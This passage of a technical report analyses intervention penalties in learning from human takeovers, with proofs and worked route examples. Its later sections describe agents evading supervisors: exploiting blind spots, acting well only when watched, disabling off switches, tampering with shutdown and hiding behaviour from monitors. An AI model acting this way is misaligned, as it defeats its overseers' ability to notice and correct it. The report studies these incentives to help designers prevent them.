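$J$ includes whatever the supervisor does after a takeover, so one condition is that $\pi^*$ must be at least as good as any combination of agent and supervisor. This holds if the agent could in principle do everything the supervisor does. It can fail if the supervisor has better information, for instance when a human can see round a corner that the robot's cameras do not cover. The best result may then require a takeover, and a large enough penalty will make the agent give up that result to avoid the takeover.

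If the best policy does trigger some interventions, the same reasoning limits the damage. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal with the penalty. It scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective, and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lambda\,\bigl(N(\pi^*) - N(\hat\pi)\bigr) \;\le\; \lambda\,N(\pi^*)$$

The agent gives up at most λ in task reward for each intervention it avoids. A small penalty therefore cannot do much harm, even if the supervisor intervenes for poor reasons.

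### PHIL's proof and the missing refund

Wu and colleagues claim more than this. Their theorem is that PHIL's penalty never changes which policy is optimal, as long as the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. To prove it, they look for a potential that reproduces the penalty. Writing $r_{\text{pen}}$ for the penalty, which is −10, they set

$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma & \text{if } s \text{ is unacceptable}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

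A step from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one then produces $\gamma \cdot r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma - 0 = -10$, which matches the penalty. A step between two acceptable states produces zero, which also matches.

The proof leaves out the step on which the car leaves the unacceptable state. On that step the potential produces $0 - r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma$, a gain of about 10.5 at PHIL's discount factor of 0.95. Discounted by one step, the gain is exactly 10, which cancels the penalty. If the car spends several steps in unacceptable states, the gain is spread over several steps, but its discounted total is still 10. PHIL's actual rule has no such gain. Assuming that the human acts in time and the car never enters the unacceptable state doesn't fix the proof either, because the potential would then produce no penalty.

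The theorem needs a human whose judgement of each state never changes. Wu and colleagues concede that this is hard to maintain in practice, since people tire, different people disagree, and nobody can sort camera images exactly into acceptable and unacceptable. But the argument would fail even with a perfectly consistent human, because the agent never gets the penalty back. Their conclusion may still be right for their driving tasks if the best drive through the traffic never calls for a takeover, but that would follow from the inequality above, not from potentials.

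A penalty with the refund would also fail to discourage the agent from relying on rescue, because it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The car that heads for the wall would again tie with the car that drives well. To break that tie, designers need a term that can change the ranking.

### A worked example with three routes

The size of the penalty determines how far the ranking changes. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a fast route, which earns a reward of 10 and leads to a takeover in 30 per cent of runs, or by a careful route, which earns 8 and leads to a takeover in 5 per cent. It can also idle, which earns nothing and never leads to a takeover. Each run has at most one takeover, a run with a takeover still earns its full reward, and rewards are not discounted. With a penalty of $p$ per takeover, the average totals are $10 - 0.3p$ for the fast route, $8 - 0.05p$ for the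 careful route and 0 for idling.

| Penalty $p$ | Fast route | Careful route | Idling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Fast |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 0 | Fast |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Careful |
| 100 | −20 | 3 | 0 | Careful |
| 200 | −50 | −2 | 0 | Idling |

The careful route scores highest only when the penalty $p$ is between 8 and 160. Below 8, the fast route scores higher because the careful one gives up 2 points of reward to save less than that in penalties ($0.25p$). Above 160, idling scores higher because the careful route's penalties ($0.05p$) exceed the 8 points it earns over idling.

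This range depends on the supervisor as well as on the task. If a tired supervisor misses half of the cases, the takeover rates drop to 15 and 2.5 per cent and the range becomes 16 to 320. A penalty of 10 was enough before, but the fast route now scores 8.5 and the careful one 7.75, so the robot goes back to the fast route. If the supervisor is instead nervous and takes over in 20 per cent of careful runs, the range shrinks to between 20 and 40. At 24 per cent, no penalty makes the careful route the best of the three, because it earns no more per takeover than the fast one.

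Rescue rates also change during training. A robot that is still learning the careful route might need rescuing on 60 per cent of its attempts, and with a penalty of 20 the route would then average −4. Idling is better at that stage, but a robot that settles on idling stops collecting the experience that would have made the careful route worthwhile. Something similar may explain why the HACO agent trained with a constant penalty never left its starting point.

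If the designer drops the task reward, as in RLIF, idling is best at every penalty, unless the supervisor objects to idling too.

### The policies that a supervisor leaves alone

Pronovost and colleagues study this last situation in general. They describe a policy by its *visitation distribution*, the share of its time that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

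$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The description is convenient because the average task reward and the average intervention rate are both weighted sums of these shares. If the agent may choose at random between actions in any state, the achievable distributions form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides, usually in very many dimensions.

For the three routes, the shape is a triangle, provided the robot picks a route at the start and keeps to it. Each corner is one route, and a robot that takes the careful route half the time and idles otherwise is halfway along the edge between those two corners. The intervention rate varies linearly across the triangle, so it is lowest at a single corner, along a whole edge or, if the rate is the same everywhere, across the entire triangle. In a general polytope, the lowest points likewise form a corner,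 an edge or a flat side, and Pronovost and colleagues call this set the *minimal-intervention face*.

How large the face is depends on when the supervisor intervenes. At one extreme, a supervisor who stops every action that differs from the best one leaves a single policy on the face, the optimal one. A supervisor who objects only to one particular action in one particular state leaves an enormous face. To measure informativeness, Pronovost and colleagues take the difference in true task reward between the best and the worst policy on the face:

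$$\sup_{d,\,d'\,\in\,\mathcal D_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^*\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\min}$ is the face, $r^*$ is the task reward (which the agent never sees), and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum. The interventions are more informative when the difference is smaller. If the supervisor overrides the fast route but never the careful route or idling, the face is the edge between the careful route and idling, and the difference in reward per run is 8.

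Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the difference is at most ε, every policy on the face is within ε of the best policy on the face, which is not necessarily the best policy for the task. With the original takeover rates of 30, 5 and 0 per cent, the face consists of idling alone. The difference is then zero, so the interventions are as informative as possible by this measure, yet the robot earns nothing. A small difference therefore ensures good performance only if a good policy is among those with the fewest interventions.

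### Why RLIF has no preference for finishing the task

If some policy avoids interventions entirely, each state has a set of permissible actions, and the policies on the face are exactly those that choose only permissible actions. An action can be impermissible even if the supervisor would allow it at the time. Entering a bend too fast, for example, might not trigger an immediate intervention, but it is impermissible if it makes a takeover unavoidable two seconds later. Interventions therefore narrow the choice of actions in each state, and something else has to determine which of the remaining actions the agent takes.

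In RLIF, the deciding factor is the learning algorithm's bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus is proportional to *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For $n$ equally likely actions, the entropy is $\log n$. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight of the bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF's solution approaches that of an agent that is restricted to permissible actions and receives no task reward, only the entropy bonus.

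Such an agent still prefers to stay away from places where the supervisor is strict. Suppose eight actions are permissible in open space, but only two near the goal. The bonus for each step is then proportional to log 8 (about 2.1) in open space and log 2 (about 0.7) near the goal, so the agent does better by staying away from the goal. This may partly explain why the simulated spacecraft that only had to avoid interventions learned to keep away from the ground. With a very small bonus, the preference is weak, and the policy the agent learns will depend largely on chance during training. A large bonus can make the agent act so randomly that it causes more interventions than the policy it started from.

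A better rule for choosing among the remaining policies would help, but no rule suits every task. The proof takes any rule and constructs a task on which it fails. The policy the rule selects must differ from any other policy on the face in how often it chooses some action in some state. The task rewards that action if the other policy chooses it more often and penalises it if it does so less often. The other policy then scores higher, so the rule selected the wrong one. For example, a robot that always prefers the careful route to idling would be wrong in a task where it should wait at the start.

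Nobody would set some of these constructed tasks, and a rule could do well on most tasks that people care about. But the result means that a cleverer algorithm cannot recover the task from the interventions alone when several policies avoid them equally well. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a task reward, a supervisor who objects to more kinds of behaviour, or a policy that already encodes some information about the task.

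### What a prior policy adds

Pronovost and colleagues choose the last of these. They assume the designer has a *prior policy*, $\pi_0$, typically trained to copy demonstrations and still far from good. Their method, RIFT, penalises the agent both for interventions and for departing from the prior:

$$\mathbb E\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right)$$

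Here $\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, ω is a small weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's choice of actions differs from the prior's. As ω approaches zero, the agent still restricts itself to permissible actions, but it now chooses between them using the reward $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the prior was more likely to take.

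Suppose the robot makes a single decision. The prior takes the fast route in 60 per cent of runs, takes the careful route in 35 per cent and idles in 5 per cent, and the supervisor overrides only the fast route. RIFT's solution keeps the prior's 35-to-5 ratio between the other two options, so the robot takes the careful route in 87.5 per cent of runs and earns 7 on average. RLIF's solution does not distinguish between them, so the robot chooses each half the time and earns 4 on average.

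The prior also guarantees that, for any ω, the optimal policy under this kind of objective has no more interventions than the prior, and strictly fewer unless the prior already has the minimum. The prior incurs no penalty for departing from itself. Any other policy does incur a penalty, so it can only achieve a better total by reducing interventions. The entropy bonus in RLIF does not give this guarantee, because it measures departure from a policy that acts at random.

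This guarantee covers only interventions. Pronovost and colleagues also bound the loss in task reward, but the bound is weak. If $\log\pi_0$ is within ε of the true reward for every permissible action, the average loss per step is at most $2\epsilon + \log|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For a reward between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 1, and with three or more actions the bound is above 1 even when ε is zero. The $\log|\mathcal A|$ term disappears only if one compares the agent with the best policy on an objective that also includes the entropy bonus.

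A more useful result describes the direction in which a small penalty moves the agent. Suppose the designer adds a slight penalty for interventions to whatever reward the current policy is optimal for. To a first approximation, the new policy is closer to an expert's if

$$\langle \phi,\; d^{\hat\pi} - d^{\pi_E}\rangle > 0$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_E$ the expert's. The left-hand side is simply the agent's intervention rate minus the rate that the expert would have under the same supervisor. So a small penalty helps as long as the supervisor would interrupt the agent more often than the expert.

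Suppose the expert in the three-route example takes the careful route, where the supervisor intervenes in 5 per cent of runs. On the fast route, the supervisor intervenes in 30 per cent of runs, so a small penalty moves a robot on that route towards the expert's behaviour. Once the robot's rate falls to 5 per cent, the condition no longer holds, and further pressure to reduce interventions can push it towards idling. Designers who know roughly how often the supervisor would interrupt a competent operator could stop reducing interventions at that rate instead of aiming for zero.

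### RLIF's guarantee

RLIF's own analysis reaches a more favourable conclusion, because it makes stronger assumptions about the supervisor. Luo and colleagues distinguish between the supervisor's skill at the task, the policy $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ that they use to make corrections, and their judgement, a value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ belonging to a possibly much better reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$. The supervisor intervenes with probability β when

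$$Q^{\text{ref}}\bigl(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)\bigr) > Q^{\text{ref}}\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr) + \delta$$

that is, when the agent's action looks worse than the supervisor's own by more than a tolerance δ. When the condition does not hold, the supervisor still intervenes with probability 1 − β, by mistake. The theorem requires β to be above one half. At exactly one half the timing would carry no information, and below it the agent would gain by acting badly. The theorem also requires that neither the supervisor's policy nor the reference policy would meet the conditions for an intervention.

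For a policy $\tilde\pi$ that exactly maximises the intervention reward, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; \min\bigl\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V$ is the expected total of the true task reward, $V^*$ is its highest possible value, and ε is the share of steps on which the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, the last term is 10. If the reference policy's value is then 5 below $V^*$ and the supervisor's is 20 below, the agent's is at most 5 + 10 = 15 below. The corresponding bound for DAgger, which relies only on the supervisor's policy, is 20 + 10 = 30.

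The theorem supports a weaker claim than Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. It compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and the method with the smaller upper bound can still have the larger error on a given task. The comparison also treats ε as the same in both bounds, although RLIF's ε is the larger of two quantities and DAgger's is only one of them.

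The proof has a more serious limitation. It shows that the learned policy's value is within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both the supervisor's and the reference policy's, so those two values can differ by at most twice that amount. RLIF seems most attractive when the supervisor judges well but acts very badly, but the theorem does not cover that case unless $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is so large that the bound is loose. The theorem therefore would not explain RLIF doing far better than a poor supervisor in experiments.

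The bound also allows idling. Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per step while it works and nothing while it idles, and the supervisor and the reference policy are both optimal. With γ at 0.99, working forever is worth 50. The supervisor values each idle step as though work would resume on the next one, which gives 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. If the tolerance δ is 0.5 or more, no single idle step is bad enough to prompt a takeover, so the machine can idle forever with a perfect score and lose the whole 50. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the bound on the loss is also 50, so this outcome is consistent with the theorem. A supervisor with a much lower tolerance would stop the machine at once.

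### SAILR's guarantee

SAILR, the method Wagener, Boots and Cheng present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), avoids the problem of idling by keeping the task reward and using interventions only for safety. Its supervisor is a program with a *backup policy* μ. Before each action, the program estimates how much more likely failure is if the agent acts than if the backup policy takes over. This difference is the "advantage" in the title. If it is too large, the backup policy takes control and guides the machine to safety.

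The agent trains on an altered record in which an intervention leads to a state it can never leave, with a single reward of −1. Whatever the backup policy earned afterwards does not count. An agent that heads for a wall therefore gets −1 when the supervisor intervenes and loses any reward it could have earned on the rest of the trip. The agent cannot gain by relying on rescue, provided that the other rewards are not negative. Wagener and colleagues assume that these rewards lie between 0 and 1.

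Ending the episode deters the agent more than the −1 penalty does. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy can earn up to 100 in total, so the future reward lost may be many times the penalty. When Pronovost and colleagues ended episodes at interventions but set the penalty to zero, the agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend that the program keep counting the estimated value of the next state after an emergency stop, so that the stated penalty is the only deterrent. In a task that deducts a little reward for every step, ending the episode could attract the agent because it would stop the deductions.

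SAILR's guarantee has two parts. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose total on the altered record is within ε of the best possible. Then, for any policy $\pi^*$ that one cares to compare it with,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \overline V^{\mu} + \epsilon$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the program would override $\pi^*$ at some point, and $\overline V$ is the probability of ending in an unsafe state, weighted towards earlier failures. Both parts describe the agent after training, running without the supervisor. Its task reward is not much below that of any policy that the program would rarely override, and it is nearly as safe as the backup policy.

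The first part resembles the earlier bound of λ for each intervention, with $2/(1-\gamma)$ in place of λ. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 200. If the three routes are scaled up so that the fast one is worth 100, the careful one 80 and idling 0, with the same override rates as before, comparison with the fast route guarantees the agent at least 100 − 60 − ε = 40 − ε, and comparison with the careful route at least 80 − 10 − ε = 70 − ε. The careful route gives the stronger guarantee, although the agent may do better than either figure. If the program would override every worthwhile policy in half of its runs, the deduction is 100, which leaves no useful guarantee. Wagener and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for safe training, because an agent cannot explore places that the supervisor never lets it reach.

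The second part is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the same ε measures both a shortfall in reward and an increase in the probability of failure. At γ = 0.99, a policy that comes within 1 per cent of the highest conceivable reward may have an ε of 1, in which case the bound on its failure probability guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1. To keep the extra risk below one percentage point, ε must be below 0.01, which is a ten-thousandth of that reward. It is usually impossible to verify such precision for a neural network.

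The assumptions about the supervisor are modest by comparison. The backup policy must be safe from the starting state, but not from every state, and it can be bad at the task. Unsafe states must be permanent and give no reward, and the rule for intervening must meet certain technical conditions. Unlike RLIF's supervisor, the program does not have to recognise slow or pointless behaviour, because the task reward already discourages it. But the designer has to write that task reward, which RLIF was meant to make unnecessary.

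Neither guarantee covers a supervisor whose rule for intervening changes in response to the agent's behaviour, as a person's might after hours of watching the same machine.

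## When an agent avoids the supervisor instead of the mistake

A mistake is not enough to cause an intervention. The supervisor also has to notice the mistake and be able to stop it. Leaving needless takeovers aside, the chance of an intervention in a run is

$$P(\text{intervention}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{noticed}\mid\text{fault}) \times P(\text{able to act}\mid\text{noticed})$$

Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in 40 per cent of runs, and the operator notices 90 per cent of these mistakes and can stop 90 per cent of the ones they notice. The operator then takes over in about 32 per cent of runs. Halving any one of these three rates cuts takeovers to about 16 per cent of runs and halves the average penalty. The training program records only the takeover, so it rewards all three reductions equally.

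The designer wants the first factor to fall, but even that can happen for a bad reason, as with the simulated spacecraft that never lands. A car can lower the second factor by drifting out of its lane too slowly to alarm the safety driver, and the third by going so fast that a mistake causes a collision before anyone can brake. The agent doesn't need a concept of a supervisor to learn any of this, because trial and error reinforces whatever behaviour led to a smaller penalty.

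### A route with damage that nobody sees

The three-route example changes a lot if the robot has a fourth route that earns 9. On every run of this route, the robot scrapes against something behind a shelf, where the operator can't see it. The operator never overrides the robot, so the route's average total is 9 whatever the penalty.

| Penalty $p$ | Fast route | Careful route | Hidden damage | Idling | Best choice |
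|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 | Fast |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 9 | 0 | Hidden damage |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 | Hidden damage |
| 200 | −50 | −2 | 9 | 0 | Hidden damage |

The hidden route scores higher than the careful one at every penalty, and higher than the fast one once $p$ exceeds 3.3. Without the hidden route, any penalty between 8 and 160 made the robot take the careful one. Now no penalty does, and raising it only increases the hidden route's advantage. A moderate penalty may even be worse than none. With no penalty, the robot takes the fast route, where the operator sees the trouble and steps in. With a penalty of 5, it takes the hidden route and causes damage on every run, while its intervention rate falls from 30 per cent to zero.

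Better detection can make the robot careful when a larger penalty cannot. If the operator adds a camera behind the shelf and takes over in a share $q$ of the hidden runs, the hidden route earns $9 - qp$ on average. At a penalty of 20 the careful route earns 7, so the robot becomes careful once the operator catches more than 10 per cent of the hidden runs. But if the operator catches 5 per cent or less, which is the takeover rate on the careful route, no penalty will make the robot careful.

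### The case for an agent that is indifferent

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proposed nearly the opposite of an intervention penalty. They wanted agents that learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the lost reward is enough to teach the robot to stay indoors, even without a penalty for shutdowns. A penalty of 0.2 per shutdown would lower the value of going outside to 0.4.

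Orseau and Armstrong's diagnosis is that the robot learns about the shutdowns as if they were part of its task. They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state $s$, the machine follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ expresses how strongly the state calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that the supervisor imposes (backing away from a cliff, for instance), and $\theta_t$ caps the probability of an interruption. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if the agent's own policy π approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even though the interruptions continue. The cap has to start below 1 and rise only gradually, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what lies beyond it.

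Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, moves the estimate for the last action towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

while Sarsa, another, moves it towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the machine actually executed next. If the supervisor forced that action, Sarsa includes its value in the estimate for the move before. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, whatever the supervisor did. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

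The paper's counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state for 0.9 per step, or move to the second and earn 1 per step. In the second state, the supervisor may force an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where no interruptions occur. A small correction makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action actually taken.

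PHIL's update, like that of many methods with intervention penalties, already has this corrected form because it uses $Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))$. In the ideal case of a complete table of values and unlimited experience, an agent trained this way without a penalty would have no reason to avoid its supervisor. RLIF and GAINS subtract the penalty from the reward for the agent's own last move. All of these updates count that reward, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid its supervisor.

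Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function and that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. Under those assumptions, a car that is indifferent to takeovers would learn about walls by sometimes hitting them. But people add intervention penalties because they cannot write the reward or cannot accept the collisions. An indifferent agent doesn't get the information that the takeovers were supposed to supply.

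Later work also questions whether indifference is the right ideal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. Similarly, an operator would probably like a stuck robot to ask for help, but a penalty on every takeover discourages this. An indifferent agent has no reason either to hide its mistakes or to reveal them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a proposal by Carey and Everitt that an agent should keep the human informed enough to request a shutdown when one would be beneficial.

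### Tests in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests for problems of this kind in grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells. In the off-switch test, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a detour to press a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the returns as 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour. An interrupted trip returns −100, so the direct route averages −29, which is 67 points less than the agent gets by pressing the button.

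Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the rewards its own policy collects, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But this worked only because the researchers altered the program to record the action the machine executed during an interruption instead of the one the agent had proposed.

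Leike and colleagues attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy (it estimates the value of the policy it is following) or off-policy (it can learn about a different one). Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the deciding factor is instead the objective the algorithm satisfies in the limit. The corrected Sarsa is on-policy, yet in the long run it learns the same policy as the off-policy Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, fully account for interventions and disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's version of the test.

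They also found that indifference has a drawback. In another gridworld, there is a flask of whisky on the agent's path, and drinking it gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. In both tests something replaces the agent's chosen action, so an algorithm that ignores replacements also ignores damage to itself. A designer can get the right behaviour in both only by deciding in advance which replacements the algorithm should treat as part of the world.

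The absent-supervisor test is closer to an intervention penalty. The agent can take a shortcut or go the long way round. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe this. Taking the shortcut loses the agent 30 points, but only when the supervisor is present. According to the figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the shortcut returns 47 without the punishment and 17 with it, and the long way returns 41. The policy with the highest return is to go the long way under supervision and take the shortcut otherwise, and both A2C and Rainbow learned it. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions did not prevent this, because the supervisor's presence changed the reward itself.

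If the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was there, the shortcut would average 32 and the long way would always be better. The supervisor would need to attend only a little over a fifth of the episodes to make the long way better. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. *Parenting* (2019) instead gave the agent no training signal for unsupervised actions, so it never learned that the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent. After training with the supervisor present, the agent followed the best policy in 96 of 100 trials with the supervisor removed and ran into a wall in the other four.

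Langlois and Everitt designed another test in which the agent can deceive its supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the reward has a flaw it can exploit. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

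Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were stopped each time. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and collected a reward of 1. Evolution strategies found a policy that did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the full reward of 3. None of the four did the task properly in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the two algorithms that were always stopped are arguably the best of the four, because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

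Those algorithms could ignore the −3 because the program attached it to the supervisor's action, as PHIL does with its penalty. RLIF would attach the deduction to the agent's decision to choose reality. If that decision carried a further deduction of 3, Q-learning would value it at no more than −3 + 3 = 0, compared with about 1 for the simulation, so it would avoid the supervisor too.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept being stopped

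*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative to both penalties and indifference, in which a robot has a positive reason to let a human stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, is uncertain. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

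If the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human knows the true value and decides rationally, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

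The argument depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. If it believed instead that the human presses the switch at random 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by acting at once. An intervention penalty has a similar effect. With a rational human and a penalty of λ for each press, waiting is worth 6 − 0.4λ, which falls below 2 when λ exceeds 10. Above that level, a robot that would otherwise have waited for the human's decision does better by disabling the switch.

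Humans also make mistakes. When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(\pi_H'(U)\bigr) - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions closely track the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were random. A car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly certain what it should do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so Δ is negative and the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

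These results cover a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds uncertainty necessary when the human's rationality is limited. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist a shutdown, so uncertainty may not be enough.

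The agents in this report have no such uncertainty. A program trained on $r_t - \lambda o_t$ receives one number per step and treats it as correct. Takeovers can teach it that certain moves are bad, but not that reducing takeovers might be the wrong goal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in oversight, the possibility of an override is a disadvantage for almost any goal. Such an agent could leave the override in place and keep people from using it, either by making itself indispensable or by influencing those in charge. An intervention count could not distinguish this from good behaviour. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength, so it does not predict what any particular system will do.

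Adjusting λ may not be enough to remove the difficulty, whatever value is chosen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents with abilities such as shutting themselves down or rewriting their own rewards. It proves that no single reward function can make such agents meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in all the situations the paper covers. A task reward minus an intervention penalty is still a single reward function, so the result applies to it.

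### When the agent cannot reach the supervisor

Much of this barely applies to a robot arm that puts pegs in holes. The arm can only make small movements of its gripper, so it can't disable the operator's controller or rewrite its rewards. Iavorskaia and colleagues added their penalty because the task reward comes only at the end of an attempt, and they wanted an earlier signal that would improve the arm's movements. According to *UniIntervene* (2026), existing systems of this kind treat the human's decision to intervene as determined outside the learning system. If that is right, the arm can reduce takeovers only by getting better at the task.

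But although the arm can't change the operator's standards, its movements affect whether the operator sees a reason to step in. If they didn't, the arm couldn't learn from the penalty. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for this: an agent can have an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here the chain runs from the gripper's movement, through what the operator sees, to the takeover and the penalty. The test shows only that such an incentive is possible, and it may be negligible in a small workspace in full view. Still, the robot on the hidden route had no access to its operator either. Langlois and Everitt also note that in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the agent learned to produce game situations that fooled the program filtering its actions, although it could only play the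 game.

The reply is strongest when the chance of detecting a mistake doesn't depend on what the agent does. If a supervisor misses half of all serious mistakes, whatever their kind, the designer can compensate by doubling the penalty. The reply is weaker when the supervisor catches some kinds of mistake more often than others, because the agent can then lower its penalty by switching to the kinds that are caught less often.

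Human supervisors probably catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. The participants in *Q-OIL* stepped in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. A robot that scratches the table while working at a normal pace may give them no such cue. Operators also sometimes let serious mistakes pass on purpose. Under the procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), they do not intervene after a severe deviation, such as an arm wandering off in an unrelated direction, but let the robot explore until time runs out. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator takes over from the start of the next one and completes the task. This may be a good way to teach the robot, but an intervention penalty on the same data would leave the worst deviations unpenalised and penalise an episode in which the robot had not yet done anything.

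Whether an agent can learn to avoid the supervisor also depends on what it can observe. It can exploit a permanent blind spot, such as the space behind the shelf, just by recognising the place. It can exploit a lapse of attention only if it observes some sign of the lapse, like the signal in the absent-supervisor test. A robot might learn to wait until the operator looks away if its cameras show the operator, but it can't if they show only the workpiece. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by leaving the supervisor out of the agent's observations. Limiting the machine's speed also helps, because it gives the supervisor more time to act.

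These precautions are harder to apply to software agents with broad access to a computer, since the monitoring may run on systems they can reach. In some experiments, language models trained against a monitor have learned to hide the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect instead of stopping it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) also cites tests in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

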